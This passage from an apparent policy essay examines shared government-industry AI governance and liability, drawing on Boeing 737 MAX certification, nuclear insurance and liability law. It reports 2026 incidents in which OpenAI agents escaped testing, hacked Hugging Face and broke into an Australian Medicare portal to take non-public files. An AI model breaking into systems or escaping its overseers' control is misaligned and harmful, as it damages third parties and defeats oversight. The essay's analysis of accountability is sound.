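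*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes a more ambitious case for sharing power. It argues that top-down regulation may suit AI poorly and that everyone AI affects should help govern it. It cites a survey in which more than 80% of Americans said that elected officials don't care what people like them think, so Congress is an imperfect forum too. But the chapter calls for all stakeholders to take part, and an agreement among a president and six companies leaves nearly all of them out.

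A fair test is whether an arrangement gives a public body useful power or information that it would otherwise lack. Government testing before release passes, because officials can learn about a dangerous ability early enough to warn the company or the public. The Accord passes more narrowly, because it gives the FTC public promises to hold companies to. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told NPR that holding companies to these promises was the main means of enforcement he knew of, in an interview republished by WBOI as *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). A full safe harbour could fail, because it would reduce the number of lawsuits that can force a developer to hand over documents and explain itself to a judge.

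This defence depends on Congress doing nothing. The closer Congress comes to passing a law, the more harm a voluntary scheme does if it persuades members of Congress to wait. The November election has made a law somewhat more likely, although the president could still veto it.

### Possible remedies

The easiest improvement would be for Congress to require the government to publish its review framework, the names of participating companies and a short summary of each result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The public could then ask questions about the reviews, but it would still need a forum that could act on the answers.

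Congress could also approve an arrangement for a limited time, perhaps three years, after which it would end unless members voted to renew it. The deadline would force a debate that leaders might prefer to avoid. When part of the Patriot Act was about to expire in 2015, Congress had to decide whether the government should keep collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and it ended the practice. But if safety duties expire along with everything else, a company that dislikes them only has to delay the vote. It would be better to let the companies' benefits, such as a safe harbour or an antitrust exemption, expire while their duties stay in force, so that the companies have a reason to want a vote.

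Another remedy is to give the public seats on the bodies that write the rules. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting such an offer only if governments and civil society take part and the results can be enforced. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted.

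A seat on a governing body is of little use to public members who can't check what the other members claim. Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public can challenge AI companies effectively only if people can organise, power is divided and independent information is available. For example, a consumer group with one vote and no engineers would have to accept a developer's account of its own model. Public members would need money for staff and the right to commission tests.

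Independent watchdogs could provide some of this accountability. The main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. One of the board's founding members writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta has to obey the board's decisions in individual cases but not its broader recommendations, and that Meta is the only company that funds it. The author wants AI watchdogs that choose their own members and draw on a fund that the whole industry pays into.

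This form of oversight would need to change for frontier AI because a developer can't recall model weights once people have copied them, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. A watchdog for AI would need the power to examine a model before release and to delay it, and probably only a statute could guarantee that power.

In September 2026, in the magazine Noema, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lottery and adjust the group to match the population in age, region and other traits. The members hear from experts and advocates over several weeks or months, discuss the evidence and arguments, and vote on recommendations.

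The pace of AI is a suitable subject because it is partly a question of values. Engineers can estimate how much a six-month delay would reduce the risk of an accident, but they have no special authority to decide whether the lower risk is worth waiting six months longer for a new medicine. People who serve only once also have no campaigns to fund, which makes them harder to capture in the way Stigler described. They would still depend on whoever chose the experts and wrote the questions.

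AI companies have also consulted the public. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, and Meta has run citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor warn that the company usually controls the questions in such exercises and decides what to do with the answers. Participants may never get to discuss whether the company should build a model at all.

How a government responds to a citizens' assembly matters as much as how the assembly is run. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The government put the question to a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An American assembly on AI would have a better chance of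 affecting policy if Congress agreed beforehand to vote on its recommendations by a fixed date. The assembly could then tell a regulator how much risk the public would accept, but the regulator would still need the power to inspect the labs and stop a release.

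## Who is responsible when a jointly governed system causes harm?

Under current American law, the developer is usually responsible, because a government that approves a product is rarely liable for the harm the product causes. Joint governance could change this by giving the developer legal protection along with the approval. A victim might then be unable to recover compensation from either the developer or the government.

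### The problem of many hands

Suppose a model shuts down a hospital's computers a month after its release. The company's testers could truthfully say that they expected government reviewers to check the model too. The reviewers could truthfully reply that they tested only for help with making weapons and trusted the company on everything else. The auditor could also have been right when it confirmed that the company followed its own procedures.

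When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them deserves blame for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to judge each person by what they caused and what they chose to do, and rejected blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, people's actions combine to cause an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility in the hospital's case looks fragmented, since the reviewers should have told the company what they were leaving out and the company should have asked.

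Extra reviewers can make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous flaws, while each of three reviewers who rely on one another misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, 12.5% of the flaws will get past all three, which is more than the one careful reviewer would miss.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends partly on what people knew or should have known. Legal liability sometimes applies to people who deserve no blame, as when the law makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake. A duty to repair can also fall on someone who isn't mainly to blame. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, the agency that ran the portal had to secure it, even if OpenAI deserved most of the blame.

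### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees certify some of the work. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it. Boeing paid these employees, but they acted for the government when they certified that a part met federal standards.

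The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had let Boeing approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Key FAA engineers didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development.

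After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee found that Boeing had concealed information, and in its announcement it called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, although official guidance assumed four. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had felt undue pressure.

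Other inquiries divided responsibility differently. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the first crash, including mistakes by the airline and a badly calibrated sensor from an American repair shop. A panel set up by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation worked well. This offers limited reassurance, because those procedures had approved an aircraft model that crashed twice in less than five months.

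These inquiries could still establish who had done what, but it was harder to impose consequences on individuals. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reported that Boeing lost billions of dollars. In January 2021, the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and the rest was a fine. Families also sued Boeing, which settled most of the cases.

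Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement, but in 2025 they made another deal with the company, worth about $1.1 billion. A judge dismissed the case that November. A jury acquitted the only person to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing.

The FAA doesn't appear to have paid the families anything. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), which concerned a fire on an earlier Boeing jet, the Supreme Court had ruled that victims could not sue the government over the FAA's decision to check only a sample of manufacturers' work. The law that lets people sue the federal government excludes such policy choices.

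Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but tightened the conditions:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including later changes to them.
- The FAA can't delegate work on certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
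- Manufacturers' employees gained legal protection when they report safety problems.

The Act has helped only partly. In 2024, an expert panel it created reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example through their pay. The internal teams the Accord calls for will face similar pressure, and they have no public authority to report to.

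### Three ways the state can shield a company

The safe harbour proposed for certified AI firms is the most direct form of protection from liability. If a criminal misused a model to harm a hospital, and the safe harbour blocked the hospital's claim against the developer, the hospital could still sue the criminal, but the criminal may be abroad or have no money.

The hospital might also sue the certifier, though this can be slow and uncertain. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until regulators stopped it in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified its quality controls. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, and left compensation largely to national law. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent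 in 2021.

A California hospital would keep its claim against the developer because SB 813, as enacted, left out what the law firm Pillsbury had called a "certification shield".

The contractor defence protects companies that build what the government orders. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards and the water held it shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeal court overturned the award.

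By five votes to four, the Supreme Court adopted a test that protects a military supplier from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. The majority reasoned that suppliers would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government and that juries would second-guess military decisions. Justice Brennan objected that the Court had created an immunity that Congress had declined to pass. Families of service members generally can't sue the government over deaths on duty either, so they might receive only military benefits.

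Ordinary testing by CAISI probably wouldn't trigger this defence, because its staff examine a finished model and don't approve a design. The defence is more likely to cover an AI system that the Pentagon ordered to its own specifications, or a model from a jointly run laboratory, although courts disagree about whether it extends beyond military equipment. The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about, which gives a developer a reason not to search for them thoroughly.

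The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry pays for an accident. The owner of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If damages exceed that amount, all reactor owners must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims if damages exceed this cap, but not to provide any particular amount.

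In return, victims of a sufficiently serious accident don't have to prove that anyone was careless, because the owner gives up most of its legal defences. The money also covers claims against the reactor's suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which of many companies caused the accident. This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands. The cap is harder to defend, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times $16 billion.

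A similar fund for AI would need much larger contributions from each company. The nuclear fund spreads its cost across more than 90 American reactors, but if only the six companies that signed the Accord split a $16 billion fund equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion.

### A regulator that owns shares

A government that regulates a company and holds shares in it can lose money by enforcing the law. If a public fund held the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI, a safety order that reduced the company's value by a tenth from November's level would lower the value of the stake by about $6.25 billion. Large damages awards would also lower its value, so the government would have a financial reason to support a safe harbour. As a shareholder, the government would not normally have to pay the victims itself.

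The Volkswagen case shows that the conflict is real but doesn't always prevent punishment. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes in the company, and its premier sits on the supervisory board. American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015. That autumn the premier's office sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal. He later said the company was only checking facts and that he had kept his criticism in the speech. Prosecutors in Lower Saxony still fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and the money went to the state.

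The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends that governments separate the officials who manage shareholdings from those who regulate the companies. That would help, but both groups could still answer to the same president. Oversight is safer if an authority without a stake in the company can also act. American regulators did so with Volkswagen, and a state attorney general could do so if the federal government owned part of OpenAI.

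### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI alone ran the July 2026 test from which its agents escaped, so no government shared the decision. The agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part five days later.

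California's main AI safety law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. State officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, but generally not a break-in that only exposes data. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company now wants developers to monitor models in training for attempts to get past other organisations' security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

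Two lawsuits test who is liable. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California state court, claiming that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. The nonprofit bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent on the Hugging Face breach, and says a developer can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it" (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

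An AI agent can't own property or go to prison, so liability has to fall on a person or a company. But California's anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a computer without permission, and OpenAI can argue that nobody there knew about this attack while it was happening. That is why the nonprofit stresses what OpenAI knew beforehand. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid the problem, because the victim would need to prove only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

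California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. The company replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

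The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million in a California case over pelvic implants because the courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications.

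Other officials have started investigations. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand for more openness from a coalition of 15 states. The FTC and the European Commission are also asking questions.

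### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get private data from another Australian health body, the agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the Australian government gave to parliament.

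OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after learning of it. The email sat in a public mailbox for about 36 hours before staff saw it. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials did not hear of the incident until 19 September.

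The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. The portal was outdated, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, which will also examine why the government's systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

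Australian officials therefore share some responsibility for the weak portal and the slow response. This doesn't excuse the break-in or OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Australia doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI, although California's complaint mentions the incident.

### If a government reviewer had approved the model

The American government's voluntary review probably wouldn't have prevented either incident, because it takes place shortly before release and these agents ran on internal models. If OpenAI had needed a joint board's approval for the training and testing, a good reviewer might have asked why it had switched off safeguards on agents that could find a way onto the internet. If the reviewer had missed this, the board's approval would have helped OpenAI in court.

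OpenAI could have told a jury that government experts considered its precautions adequate. In most American negligence cases, following official rules is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. The company could also have used the government's approval to answer the claim that it misled people about its safeguards.

A federal statute might go further and block lawsuits under state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against a man whose heart catheter had burst during a procedure, because federal officials had approved the device before it went on sale and the statute barred states from adding different requirements. The law on drugs had no such clause, and the following year the court upheld about $6.7 million in damages for a musician who had lost an arm after being given an approved drug. Victims' ability to sue under state law over a federally reviewed AI system could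 therefore depend on a sentence or two in the statute, such as the clause OpenAI wants, which would override state laws on frontier risks.

Hugging Face would have struggled to sue the reviewers, for the same reason that crash victims struggle to sue the FAA. Such suits can proceed when officials break a specific rule. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine, because the family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required. If a statute specified exactly what AI reviewers had to check, victims would have a better chance of holding the government liable when reviewers skipped a check.

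An approval can also embarrass the authority that gave it. Bonta's office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, as The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* notes, and obtained safety commitments from the company as part of it. He sued OpenAI anyway, so an earlier role doesn't always stop an official from acting. But he had approved the company's structure, not the test that went wrong.

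### Allocating responsibility in advance

Supporters of joint governance can answer that sharing work doesn't have to blur responsibility. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) approaches the problem of many hands by designing responsibility into an organisation before anything fails. A joint arrangement could even be clearer than the present one, because the parties would have to write down who decides what.

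The simplest rule is to give each decision one named duty-holder, who needs the authority and staff to do the job. The table illustrates this rule for a developer and a government testing agency. No law currently requires this division of duties.

| Decision | Duty-holder | What the duty-holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off safeguards for a test | The company's head of research | Record the reason and confirm that the model can't reach outside systems |
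| Stopping a run | The safety officer on duty | Stop it at the first credible sign of escape, without asking permission |
| Government approval | A named official at the testing agency | State what the agency tested and what it left out |
| Release | The chief executive | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Warning victims | The company's head of security | Reach someone responsible at the affected organisation within three days of discovery |

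The second row would have mattered on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI detected another escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each important area of the business, and regulators can fine that person. In 2018, the bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurances that the new system was ready.

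Naming the people responsible carries risks. A company may choose a scapegoat with little power, so the law should require it to name someone senior. A named official may also refuse to approve anything, because the public notices a disaster more readily than a useful product that arrives late. The agency could reduce this risk by giving officials a deadline and judging them on whether they followed a sound process.

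Approval should not make a developer immune from liability. The statute could say that a review is evidence of care but that the developer remains liable for negligence. American car-safety law contains a similar clause, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the clause did not preserve every lawsuit. Congress would therefore need to state its intention explicitly.

Developers would also need insurance or a shared fund large enough to pay likely claims. The nuclear system's shared contributions and easier claims would be worth copying, but not its cap on liability. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but few will offer unlimited cover for a technology with so little accident history. No fund could compensate people for the worst disasters that AI researchers fear.

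Finally, the public needs incident reports from someone other than the companies involved. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* recommends independent investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. It publishes its findings, but lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages. This makes people more willing to talk, and the underlying facts remain available to victims. California says that when the state filed its lawsuit, OpenAI had made public only 27 loss-of-control incidents, about a third of those it had admitted to investigators. Anyone affected by the others may not know they have a claim.
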